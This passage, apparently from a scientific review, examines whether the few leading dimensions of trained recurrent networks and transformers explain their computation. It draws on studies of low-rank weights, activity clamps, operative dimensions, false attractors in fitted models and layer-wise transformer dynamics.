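where W₀ holds the random starting weights and ΔW the changes due to training. Training could alter every weight freely. Afterwards, they replaced ΔW with its few strongest patterns and checked whether the network still worked.

When the recurrent weights started at zero, ranks of 2, 4 and 6 were enough for the three tasks. When they started at random values, the rank needed to bring the error below 5% of its initial value stayed between 2 and 10.

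The trained weights, W₀ + ΔW, still had full rank because W₀ did. ΔW had also developed to work with the particular random weights in W₀. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW unchanged, performance fell sharply unless the starting weights were very weak.

A low-rank change in the weights does not establish that the activity is low-dimensional either, because even the rank of the full weight matrix does not determine the dimension of the activity. The ring of switching units has weights of rank 2, but its outputs fill N dimensions. Conversely, Valente and colleagues reproduced the trajectories of a full-rank network with a rank-one model. Anyone who calls a trained network "low-rank" or "low-dimensional" needs to specify whether they mean the change in the weights, the weights themselves or the activity.

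The difference was large in a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, which had 256 units per layer and was trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When Schuessler and colleagues kept the random starting weights and added a rank-10 approximation of the changes made by training, the network reached its full final accuracy. When they truncated the complete weight matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the rank to come close.

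A simplified linear model suggests that the changes have such low rank partly because of the order in which patterns in ΔW grow. The strongest pattern initially grows in proportion to training time, while the next grows with the cube of training time. The error becomes small enough for training to stop before most of the later patterns have grown much.

### The size of the output weights

Output weights provide another way to change the solution without changing the task. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* starts from the identity

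y = ρ |r| |x|

where |r| is the size of the output weights, |x| is the size of the activity, and ρ measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The task fixes y. Noise during training prevents |x| from becoming very small, because tiny activity would be unstable. Small output weights therefore require a large ρ, and the researchers call the resulting dynamics *aligned*. Large output weights require a small ρ, and the dynamics are *oblique*: most of the activity lies in directions that the readout nearly ignores.

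In one experiment, networks learned to produce a pair of outputs that rotated either clockwise or anticlockwise. In an aligned network, the first two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In an oblique network, they reconstructed almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and it took eight components to pass 0.9. Yet the two networks had similar embedding dimensions, with 90% of the variance in four dimensions for the aligned network and five for the oblique one. In the plane of the oblique network's first two components, the activity rotated in the same direction whether the output rotated clockwise or anticlockwise.

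Across five tasks, large output weights led to oblique dynamics, and oblique networks trained on the same task differed more from one another than aligned ones did. Standard software produces large output weights by default. A researcher who keeps the defaults may therefore get a different kind of solution from one who changes them, even on the same task.

Noise also affects how long lazy learning lasts. In recurrent networks with large output weights, training first finds a lazy solution that is not robust to noise. If there is noise during training, a slower second phase then turns this solution into an oblique one. The lazy networks in Bordelon's analysis had no noise in their activity, so their solutions might not last in a noisier network or in a brain.

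Recordings from monkeys vary within this range. The correlation between activity and hand velocity was 0.04 to 0.07 when monkeys turned a pedal, and about 0.13 when they moved a hand or finger to targets or through mazes. In brain-computer interface experiments, the correlation between activity and cursor velocity was 0.17 to 0.23. The interface values are higher partly because experimenters usually choose output weights that lie within the leading components. Even if training reliably produced one kind of low-dimensional solution, that solution would match some of these recordings better than others.

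### How much trained networks differ

Many of these results come from a few networks or settings. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested how general they are in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, producing sine waves, and adding up evidence chosen by context. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two kinds of unit, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random starts for each.

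The geometry of the activity varied considerably with the architecture and the type of unit, but the arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In the flip-flop task, for example, networks of every architecture stored the memories at stable points linked by saddles, as Sussillo and Barak's network had. This is good evidence that training favours a particular kind of solution, though the comparison was somewhat selective. The method required equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number (fewer than 10%).

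Networks with the same arrangement of fixed points could still differ in how many dimensions they used. In the context task, all the architectures formed an approximate line attractor, but the simplest networks added up evidence along one linear pattern of activity, while networks with gates spread the same computation across many patterns.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even among networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their simplest example has two units and four weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 such networks. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, some circled through the target on a limit cycle, and in others the activity passed through the target and then died away. A two-unit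 network can't have more than two dimensions, so low dimension does not determine which rule a network follows.

They also trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three timing and memory tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after an equal interval. Some networks followed the same path through state space during both intervals, while others used separate regions. Four types of solution covered 93% of the networks. The types often performed equally well on the training intervals and differed only on unfamiliar ones, where some networks responded before the second pulse arrived.

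The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also tested the context task and found that the networks' responses to unfamiliar conditions varied considerably in degree but not in kind. Turner's group conjectures that the tasks chosen by Maheswaranathan's group constrain a network more because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas a timing task requires one only at the end.

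Experiments by Qian and Pehlevan in 2025 suggest that trained networks can agree with one another even when there is more than one way to do a task. In the context task, all of their ordinary networks found line attractors, across 40 combinations of random start and starting weight size. Large starting weights changed the type of solution in Bordelon's linear integrator, but this result suggests that they do not always do so in nonlinear networks. Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict a reference network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but they used oscillating activity instead of storing the running total at fixed or slow points. Other networks learned the flip-flop without relying on stable fixed points. The alternative solutions, which ordinary training had never reached, performed better than the ordinary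 ones in some difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

### Penalties on weights, activity and noise

Training favours some solutions partly because it makes certain properties costly. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied the effect of different costs on a linear network with one number to remember. The network receives a pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. Its output at other times does not matter. Qian and Pehlevan looked for the solution that minimises

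total activity + λ × (sum of squared weights)

When λ is large, the penalty falls mainly on the weights. The best network then has recurrent weights of rank one and holds the number along a single direction throughout the delay. When λ is small, the penalty falls mainly on activity, and the best networks stay nearly silent until the answer is due, using something close to a chain that amplifies a faint signal as it passes along. The activity penalty can never fall below τ/N, but longer chains keep lowering it, so the best rank keeps rising as λ falls. The optimal rank for remembering one number can therefore be one or very high, depending on λ.

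In these networks, the dimension of the activity, measured by the participation ratio, stayed small even when the weights had high rank, because the signal was so much stronger at the end of the chain that the last stages held most of the variance.

Quiet networks have a drawback: they are sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the activity that a pulse of size 1 produces, and let q(t) measure how strongly a small disturbance at time t, in each direction, would change the final output. Their product q(t) · x(t) equals 1 throughout the delay, because the activity at any moment has to lead to the correct final output. If the activity x is very small, q must be very large. Adding up the squares over time gives

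E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total activity cost and E_q the sensitivity to noise. A network can reduce one of them only so far before the other has to rise.

When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty on noise sensitivity, the activity could no longer fade almost to nothing during the delay. High-rank weights were still best when large weights were only lightly penalised, but the participation ratio now rose with the rank. Robustness to noise thus made the activity of these networks higher-dimensional. In the muscle-command networks of Sussillo and colleagues, by contrast, the ones with simple dynamics were less sensitive to noise. Noise alone does not explain their simplicity, however, because their training included penalties on large weights and on complicated dynamics.

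Nonlinear networks showed a similar split. With a strong weight penalty λ, they stored one of two signals at stable fixed points, the usual solution for trained networks. When λ fell below a critical value, these fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied on a precisely timed transient trajectory.

These are optimal or near-optimal solutions for a very simple memory task, and Qian and Pehlevan do not claim to know how a brain would learn the high-rank ones. Still, their results weaken the case for drawing conclusions about brains from artificial networks. Gradient descent tends to favour small weights even without an explicit penalty, which helps to explain why trained networks so often have simple, low-rank solutions. A brain also has to limit the energy its activity uses, which favours a different kind of solution.

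### Harder tasks and larger networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how the variety of solutions depends on the task and the training. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, usually 50 per setting. Within each group, they compared the networks' recurrent weights, the rules by which their activity changed, and their errors on unfamiliar trials, most of which were twice the usual length.

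| Change in the set-up | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on unfamiliar trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Richer learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The effect of difficulty supports the contravariance principle, which holds that a harder task has fewer workable solutions. Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening a delay or requiring an additional answer. Harder tasks also led to richer learning, which moved the weights further from their random starting values, so the networks' weights differed more from one another.

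Trained networks' solutions can become more similar while also needing more dimensions. Each bit added to the flip-flop task makes the networks' dynamics more alike, but it also doubles the number of memories and raises the minimum number of dimensions by one. If the same pattern held for a very demanding task, independently trained networks might arrive at very similar solutions that need many dimensions.

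Huang and colleagues obtained their result for network size while holding the richness of learning constant. In standard set-ups, a larger network tends to learn more lazily, which can make its dynamics less like those of other networks trained on the same task. Whether size makes solutions more uniform therefore depends on how the designers scale the starting weights, the output and the learning rate.

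## Whether the leading dimensions are enough to explain the computation

The fourth premise of the inference is that the few dimensions an analysis finds are enough to explain the behaviour. Researchers usually choose those dimensions by how much variance they account for, but in the oblique networks described earlier, the output depended on directions that accounted for little of it. A low-variance direction can also matter indirectly, by influencing how the high-variance ones change next.

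### A network that finds a reward by tracking its position

Hawes and Nolan studied this possibility in recurrent networks that controlled a simulated animal on a track 200 units long. At each step the network output either "stop" or "go". After "go", the animal moved forward at a randomly varying speed, which the network then received as an input. Stopping between 95 and 105 units earned a reward. On half of the trials a cue marked the reward zone. On the rest, the network had to compute the animal's position by adding up its speeds, which is called path integration. Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks, three from each of 54 designs, and concentrated on one with 512 units.

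In that network, the first two principal components of the activity formed a loop on which each point corresponded to a place on the track. To find out whether the network used this loop, Hawes and Nolan developed an *activity clamp*. At every time step, the clamp converts the activity into principal components, sets some of them to chosen values and converts the result back into unit activity. The altered activity then drives both the network's choice and its next state. When they held the first two components at values normally seen near the reward zone, the animal stopped all along the track, and when they used values for distant places, it did not stop anywhere. The leading components therefore control the behaviour.

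However, the leading components do not control the network's behaviour alone. When all but the first four components were held at zero, the network could still track location, but it earned less reward. It needed 15 components to earn over 99% of the reward, and more than 35 when the animal moved at speeds unlike those in training. The third component, which carried information about speed, seemed important only at these new speeds. The sixth accounted for 4.1% of the variance, yet clamping it to zero cut performance on uncued trials by 93%.

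A clamp could do this much damage by forcing the network into states it never normally enters. Hawes and Nolan checked this for the sixth component and found that the activity stayed on its usual loop, with the units' firing rates in their normal range. Clamping the higher components had little effect on how well the animal's location could be decoded, so an analyst who judged the reduced network only by its map of the track would have missed the problem.

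### How weak connections correct errors

Hawes and Nolan then looked for the source of these effects in the recurrent weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one patterns, or *modes*:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode responds to activity along a direction v and drives activity along a direction u, with strength s. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the mean of the others, and they drove activity along almost the same directions as the first two principal components.

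A network rebuilt from only the five strongest modes earned over 75% of the reward at the training speeds, although it often made extra stops after the reward zone. A network needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99%. At half the usual speed, even a network with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials.

To see what the weaker modes contribute, Hawes and Nolan changed the animal's speed for a single step. Activity in the first two modes moved to the wrong place on the loop, but the full network corrected the error at the next step. When they cut the network down to two modes just before that correction, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224.

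A made-up example shows why uncorrected errors do more harm at new speeds. Suppose the leading modes alone exaggerate any departure from the average training speed by 20%, and the animal stops when the network's estimate reaches 100 units. During training, the errors on fast and slow steps roughly cancel. At half speed the errors all have the same sign, so the estimate advances by 0.4 of a normal step while the animal moves 0.5, and the animal stops at 125 units. At double speed the estimate advances by 2.2 steps while the animal moves 2, and the animal stops at 91. The truncated networks similarly overshot or never stopped at half speed and stopped too early at double speed. Their errors were less regular than in this example because the size and direction also depended on the place on the track.

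Hawes and Nolan found support for this account when they removed individual connections between modes. Without either leading mode's self-excitation, the network earned no reward on uncued trials at half speed. Reward also fell rapidly to zero as they removed a leading mode's inputs from the weaker ones. Removing the inputs to the weaker modes made almost no difference.

### How general the result is likely to be

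The clamp had similar effects in 92 successfully trained networks of different sizes and designs. Hawes and Nolan also trained a network to navigate a two-dimensional maze. With 64 modes, this network could still earn the maximum reward, but it estimated its location less accurately and took less efficient routes. With two modes, it was again unable to correct errors.

Error correction of this kind is probably most important in tasks where small errors build up. The stable fixed points of a flip-flop network correct such errors automatically, but a line attractor does not pull the state back to the right place along the line. Hawes and Nolan suggest looking for similar mechanisms in other tasks that involve continuous estimation, such as accumulating evidence, controlling eye position and timing movements. The precision a task requires should matter too. Choosing by context also involves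 a running total, but the network has to output only the total's sign, which the rank-one models of Valente and colleagues could do.

Nobody knows whether brains correct errors in this way, but low-variance directions do seem to matter in at least one brain area. Qian and Pehlevan cite studies of the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor region, in which these directions had an outsized influence on behaviour during a memory task. In their own networks, penalising total activity was enough to make the high-variance directions differ from the influential ones. Their model matched the premotor findings best when they combined moderate pressure for low activity with robustness to noise. This explanation differs from error correction, so the fourth premise can fail for more than one reason.

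The leading dimensions can also be insufficient in networks without recurrence. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small feedforward network that computed one easy and one hard feature of its input. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two principal components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

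Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a result similar to the new-speeds result in small transformers trained on nested brackets. They reduced the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, keeping only four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. A reduced model that matches the full network on ordinary inputs may therefore predict its behaviour poorly in new situations.

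### Choosing directions by their effect

The figure of 224 modes depends on ranking them by singular value. *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ranking can be misleading. The researchers trained 20 networks of 100 units on each of two tasks, making context-dependent choices and producing sine waves. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity. Yet when they rebuilt an example network for each task from the modes with the largest singular values, they needed 88 modes for the first task and 86 for the second to get close to the original performance.

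Adding modes sometimes made a network perform worse. With 60 modes, one context network worked well on a set of trials, but with 61 it gave the same answer regardless of the evidence. The extra mode slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial, which was enough to send the state to the wrong endpoint.

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by how much the network's next state would change without them. If a is a direction of length 1, removing it from the output of the weights gives

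Ŵ = W − a aᵀW

If r is the units' current output, the next state changes by an amount proportional to |aᵀWr|, which is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input the units receive at that moment. Krause and colleagues repeated the calculation at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories and combined the results into what they call *operative dimensions*. This version of the method in effect finds the main directions of the recurrent input. A second version applies the same idea to the activity that the weights respond to.

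With the first version, 15 operative dimensions were enough for the context task and 29 for the sine waves. The second version needed 27 and 41. All four are far below 88 and 86. The singular values measure how strongly the weights could respond to any possible activity, including activity that never occurs, whereas the operative dimensions reflect what the weights do in the states the network visits.

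Krause and colleagues conclude that much of the high-dimensional structure in trained weights is irrelevant to the task, while Hawes and Nolan argue against treating it as residual complexity. The activity clamp helps to show why the two results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Before activity reaches the weights W, the clamp passes it through a matrix P that keeps only the first 15 principal components. Apart from a constant input, the effective weight matrix is therefore WP, whose rank is at most 15. The clamped network earned over 99% of the reward at the training speeds, whereas truncation by singular value needed rank 224 to do as well. So the network Hawes and Nolan studied could also perform its trained task with far fewer connection patterns, as long as they were the right ones.

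Their finding that weak components matter still stands, because 15 is well above the two components that map the track. But the results could conflict in new conditions, because operative dimensions are guaranteed to reproduce a network's dynamics only at the states where the researchers sampled them. Krause and colleagues found that dimensions collected in one context worked poorly in the other, and that those from randomly chosen states worked poorly in general. Dimensions collected at ordinary speeds might therefore leave out the corrections that a network needs at half speed. Neither paper reports testing this, but researchers could calculate operative dimensions for the reward-finding network at its training speeds and then test the reduced network at other speeds.

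More complex behaviour also takes more dimensions. When Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce between one and five sine waves at once, the number of operative dimensions rose with the number of waves.

### Attractors inferred from a sample of neurons

These analyses relied on complete access to the network. Neuroscientists usually record a small fraction of a circuit, fit a model to the recorded activity, and analyse the model in place of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose mechanisms they already knew.

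In one study, researchers built two networks that could each keep a running total of an input. One was a line attractor, and the other passed the signal along a feedforward chain of activity patterns. They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity extremely well, and both appeared to be line attractors. A common test divides the slowest time constant in the fitted model by the next slowest, and a ratio above 2 is taken as a sign of a line attractor. Both models had ratios above 64, although the feedforward network had no such slow activity pattern.

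The mistake arises because a chain needs many stages to hold a memory for long. A model with only a few variables cannot reproduce those stages, so it has to use a pattern that sustains itself. Qian and colleagues derived this result for a very long chain driven by noise. If the experimenters observe only the last d units, the fitted weights approach the true connections among those units, plus a false excitatory connection of strength 1 from the earliest of them to itself. In the model, that unit generates a slow signal that really comes from unobserved units earlier in the chain.

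When the original network was a line attractor, the procedure recovered it even from 5% of the units, and symmetric networks without an attractor did not produce a false one. But finding a line attractor in a fitted model is weak evidence that the circuit contains one, because a chain could give the same result. Fitted models of some networks with low-rank weights also contained false attractors, and those of nonlinear networks could contain false limit cycles. Several standard fitting methods produced similar errors.

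This concern applies to work on real brains. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* inferred an attractor in mice from a model fitted to recordings, and noted that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) then perturbed the neurons and reported causal evidence for the attractor in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*.

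Knowing some of the wiring can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish whose true connections were known. An unconstrained model largely missed the input from one population to another and relied on false recurrent dynamics. A second model, which received a map of the possible connections between the two populations but not their strengths, recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths.

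Much of this problem disappears in an artificial network, which has no unrecorded units or unknown inputs. Researchers can test whether the network contains a chain or a line attractor by pushing its state along the supposed line and seeing whether it stays there, instead of inferring the answer from a fitted model.

But researchers can bring the problem back by keeping only a few principal components and fitting a rule to them, which leaves them with a partial recording even though the complete one was available. Qian and colleagues point out that the usual practice of choosing the smallest model that explains enough variance favours attractors for the same reason. Researchers with full access must still choose which inputs to test. Someone who tested the reward-finding network only at its training speeds would have underestimated how many components it needed.

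### Tying manifolds to connections

Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that a neural manifold is only a description unless researchers can link it to the connections that produce it. Without that link, it does not predict the effects of changing the circuit.

Their best example of such a link is the fruit fly's sense of direction. The neurons that carry the bump of activity form a physical ring in its brain. Theorists had proposed that other cells, with connections shifted to one side, would push the bump around the ring when the animal turned. More than 20 years later, researchers mapped the wiring with electron microscopes and found cells connected in this way. No one has yet identified the precise circuit behind the corresponding ring in rodents, whose direction cells are not physically arranged in a ring.

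The ring also shows why rank is an imperfect measure of how simple a circuit is. In a typical ring model, every neuron has the same pattern of connections, shifted to its own position. One list of numbers therefore specifies the whole weight matrix, yet the matrix can have high rank if each neuron connects only to close neighbours.

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a way to look for a small circuit inside a large network when the layout gives no clues. They model the activity y of the large network as

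y = Qx,  dx/dt = −x + f(w x + w_in u)

where x holds the activity of a few nodes, w their connections to one another, w_in the weights on the task's inputs u, and f is zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to one node. The small circuit must also produce the correct answers. If the fit is good and W is the large network's weight matrix, then approximately

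QᵀWQ = w

Under this equation, weakening the connection from node j to node i in the small circuit corresponds to subtracting a multiple of q_i q_jᵀ from W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. A researcher can therefore test the model by predicting the effect of a change in the small circuit and checking that prediction in the large network.

Langdon and Engel fitted an eight-node circuit to a 50-unit network that chose by motion or colour, depending on the context. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity. The method did not use the network's weights, W, but their projection onto the circuit's dimensions, QᵀWQ, had a correlation of 0.89 with the circuit's inferred connections. In the circuit, the node for each context inhibited the nodes for the evidence that was irrelevant in that context. Weakening the inhibition of colour in the motion context made the circuit's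 choices wrongly depend on colour, and the matching change to W had a similar effect on the large network.

This seems to contradict the mechanism that Mante and colleagues found, in which irrelevant evidence enters the network but does not move the state along the choice axis. But Langdon and Engel found the same selection vector in their networks and regard it as a local linear description of the inhibition. They also trained 200 networks and found three groups of circuits, all of which suppressed irrelevant evidence. The solution may still depend on the type of unit, as *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* proposes.

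Another experiment shows that a variable can be easy to read from a network without affecting its behaviour. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the motion signal from the network's activity. Along the decoder's axis, the signal looked equally strong whether or not motion was relevant. But pushing the activity along this axis hardly changed the network's choices, whereas a push of the same size along the small circuit's motion axis shifted them as predicted.

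When they applied the method to the prefrontal recordings from Mante's two monkeys, they again found suppression of irrelevant evidence. The eight-node circuits fitted the activity within their own subspaces well, but those subspaces held only 11% and 7% of the total variance. Suppression was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes, as expected if the monkeys relied on it. This evidence is much less secure than the evidence from the artificial network, because the recordings cover a small sample of neurons and nobody has tested the predicted perturbations in the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found features in prefrontal activity that a trained network lacked, including inputs with several dimensions and more slowly changing patterns.

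The method requires researchers to know which variables to look for. Langdon and Engel assigned their eight nodes to the task's two contexts, four kinds of evidence and two choices. To apply the method to a network that performs many tasks, researchers would first have to find out which variables the network uses.

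## Whether a transformer can be analysed as a dynamical system

A recurrent network has a defined state, time step and update rule. A researcher analysing a transformer the same way has to choose all three, and these choices determine what a trajectory or a fixed point would mean.

### Choosing a state, a time and a rule

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) splits the layer update given earlier into two additions. For the vector h at one position in the text, layer ℓ computes

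c = h(ℓ) + A_ℓ(h(ℓ), earlier positions)

h(ℓ+1) = c + M_ℓ(c)

A is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. M is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

If we treat each layer as a time step, a transformer applies a different rule at every step, unlike a recurrent circuit, which reuses the same one. The process is also short, with only 32 steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Attention makes the vector at each position depend on other positions in the previous layer, so two texts could produce the same vector at their last word and still diverge at the next layer because their earlier words differ.

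An analyst can deal with the other positions in two ways. One is to treat them as an outside input, which is reasonable in a language model because later positions never influence earlier ones. The other is to include every position in the state, as *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) does. That state is complete but very large, and its size changes with the length of the text. For a text of 100 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, it has 409,600 coordinates.

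If each generated token counts as a time step, the model applies the same rule at every step, but a single vector is still not a complete state because the next one also depends on the earlier text. *Chaos in reason* therefore uses a sliding window of vectors as the state, dropping the oldest and adding the newest at each step.

Many studies of step-by-step reasoning use a smaller state. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) makes explicit that the analyst has to pick a layer, a token position or a way of averaging before there is a trajectory to study. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses one state per sentence and models its movement as drift plus noise, with hidden regimes that change both. Gonzàlez I Català (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, defines the state as the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers as its reasoning unfolds. Across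 sixteen models, traces that ended in the same answer with similar uncertainty could differ substantially in how they got there. For a question with four options, this state has only three free numbers. It is low-dimensional because of how the researcher defined it, and the same three numbers could precede different continuations.

### What becomes of fixed points

If an analyst treats a transformer's layers as time steps, a fixed point loses most of its meaning. Layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and the network has no long run in which to settle. The analyst could still search for states that one layer leaves unchanged, as Sussillo and Barak did for recurrent networks, but the transformer applies that layer only once.

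Nishikawa and colleagues therefore define a "basin" as a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, which they say is not an attractor in the strict sense. Any network that gives the same output for several states has basins of this kind, so finding one is weak evidence about the dynamics. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes another obstacle in vision transformers, which process images. Their vectors grow longer with depth, so only the vectors' directions can converge.

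A transformer can reach a true fixed point or cycle in the tokens it generates. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and sees only the last 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible windows, so the model must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. This guarantee has no practical importance, but models do sometimes enter short cycles, in which they repeat the same sentence.

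Such a loop is a malfunction in a language model, whereas the flip-flop network used fixed points to store its memories. That recurrent network needed them because its state was the only record of earlier inputs. A transformer can attend to the earlier text, so it has less need for a state that stays constant.

### What a running sum looks like

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated a transformer's layers as time and the last token's residual stream as the state. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates before each attention and feed-forward step, which gave 64 snapshots per passage. The vectors grew longer with depth, neighbouring snapshots became more alike, and the average path in two dimensions was a curve.

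A sum of unrelated steps would have all these properties. Suppose that each step adds a random vector of length 1. In 4,096 dimensions random vectors are almost perpendicular, so after n steps the sum has a length of about √n. The cosine similarity between neighbouring states, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is then

√(n/(n+1))

This is 0.71 after one step, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty. Two principal components would account for about 76% of the variance of a long path, by the random-walk calculation described earlier.

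The study's most striking result has a similar problem. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate against its rate of change across layers and found an average of 10.7 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. But any coordinate that repeatedly rises and falls will circle on such a plot, because the point moves right in the upper half while the coordinate rises and left in the lower half while it falls. Shuffling destroys the continuity that a running sum provides, so this control does not show that the rotations come from training. An untrained network would have been a better comparison.

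The researchers also moved the state to various points in the plane of the first two principal components and followed it over the next 12 snapshots. When they moved it in the middle layers, it tended to return towards its usual path, but when they moved it at the first layer or near the end, it often ended far from it. This is better evidence of structured dynamics than the rotations, because the researchers changed the state and watched what followed. They did not, however, measure the effect on the model's choice of words.

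### How much a linear rule explains

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, looked for a single rule covering all the layers. A Koopman operator represents a nonlinear rule as a linear one that acts on functions of the state. In practice, they approximated it with one matrix K for each topic, fitted so that

h(ℓ+1) ≈ K h(ℓ)

held as closely as possible across all layers and 100 exam questions. They did this for 57 subjects in seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the matrix explained about 99% of the variance at each step in the middle layers. It explained none at the first layer and 73% at the last.

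The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because neighbouring states are so similar. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the state and one-tenth as long, copying the previous state is enough to explain 99% of the variance. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti found an average error of 0.190 for the fitted matrix and 0.245 for copying. The matrix therefore captured more than the similarity between neighbouring states, but it reduced the error by only 22%.

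Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. Their linearity score for adjacent layers was about 0.99 in several families of language models, but it fell considerably when they subtracted the previous state to test only what each layer added. They attribute the high score partly to how small these additions are. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) adds that the nonlinear part is not simple either. Across 36 feed-forward blocks, allowing a few products between inputs typically explained less than one extra percentage point of the variance.

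Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear version of their method, and its lowest error was 0.64. They take this as support for a linear description. But copying gives a far lower error, so the nonlinear method probably just fitted badly.

The fitted matrices carried information about the topic. When the researchers compared the 50 strongest patterns from each matrix, a subject's closest match belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. With one pattern the figure was 44%, and it levelled off only at about 30 to 50 patterns, which is more than a few variables. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that the average state for each topic, which involves no dynamics, might work as well. They also did not change the patterns to see whether the model relies on them.

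### Reusing a few layers

A rule can predict each step well and still fail when it has to run on its own predictions, because the errors build up. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by replacing the layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer, with two to four blocks that each run several times in a row. When they trained three blocks only to predict the next layer from the true previous one, the substitute classified 3.9% of images correctly. Training the blocks on their own predictions as well raised this to 72.7%, and further refinements brought it to 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original network. A two-block version reached 81.2%.

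The substitute had to reproduce the activity at every layer and still classify images, so its success is strong evidence that many layers of the vision transformer do similar work. It is not evidence that a few variables are enough, because each block was a full-sized transformer block acting on the whole high-dimensional state. The researchers reduced the number of different rules, not the number of coordinates. Giving the blocks information about which layer they were imitating added 2.5 percentage points, so the rule still depended somewhat on depth. The substitute also did worse than the original on other tasks. With three blocks, it scored 43.0 on a test of dividing images into labelled regions, compared with 47.5 for the original.

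In smaller experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that repeated blocks could reconstruct an untrained network's activity better than a trained network's. The architecture therefore partly explains why reconstruction is easy. Repeated blocks are interesting only if they also preserve a learned ability, as they did for DINOv2.

They also report that the direction of activity returns towards its usual path after a small disturbance. Growth in the length of the vectors could account for some of this. If a disturbance of length 1 displaces a vector of length 10 at a right angle, the direction changes by about 6 degrees. If later layers extend the original vector to length 50 and leave the disturbance unchanged, the difference shrinks to about 1 degree without any correction.

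### Linearised maps from layer to layer

The most careful comparison with an untrained language model comes from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. For each layer, they calculated the matrix

J_ℓ = ∂h(ℓ+1)/∂h(ℓ)

which describes how a tiny change in the layer's input alters its output. Fixed-point analysis uses the same kind of matrix, but here the researchers calculated it at states the network passes through. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives the effect of a change at the start on the state at the end.

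They counted the directions through which such changes survive using *effective rank*, a measure similar to the participation ratio. It was 6.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 possible directions, and 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B. They could also analyse OLMo 3 7B before training, and its effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. The calculation kept at most 512 directions, so the true value before training may have been higher. Training therefore reduced the number of directions through which small changes survive, so the architecture alone does not determine it.

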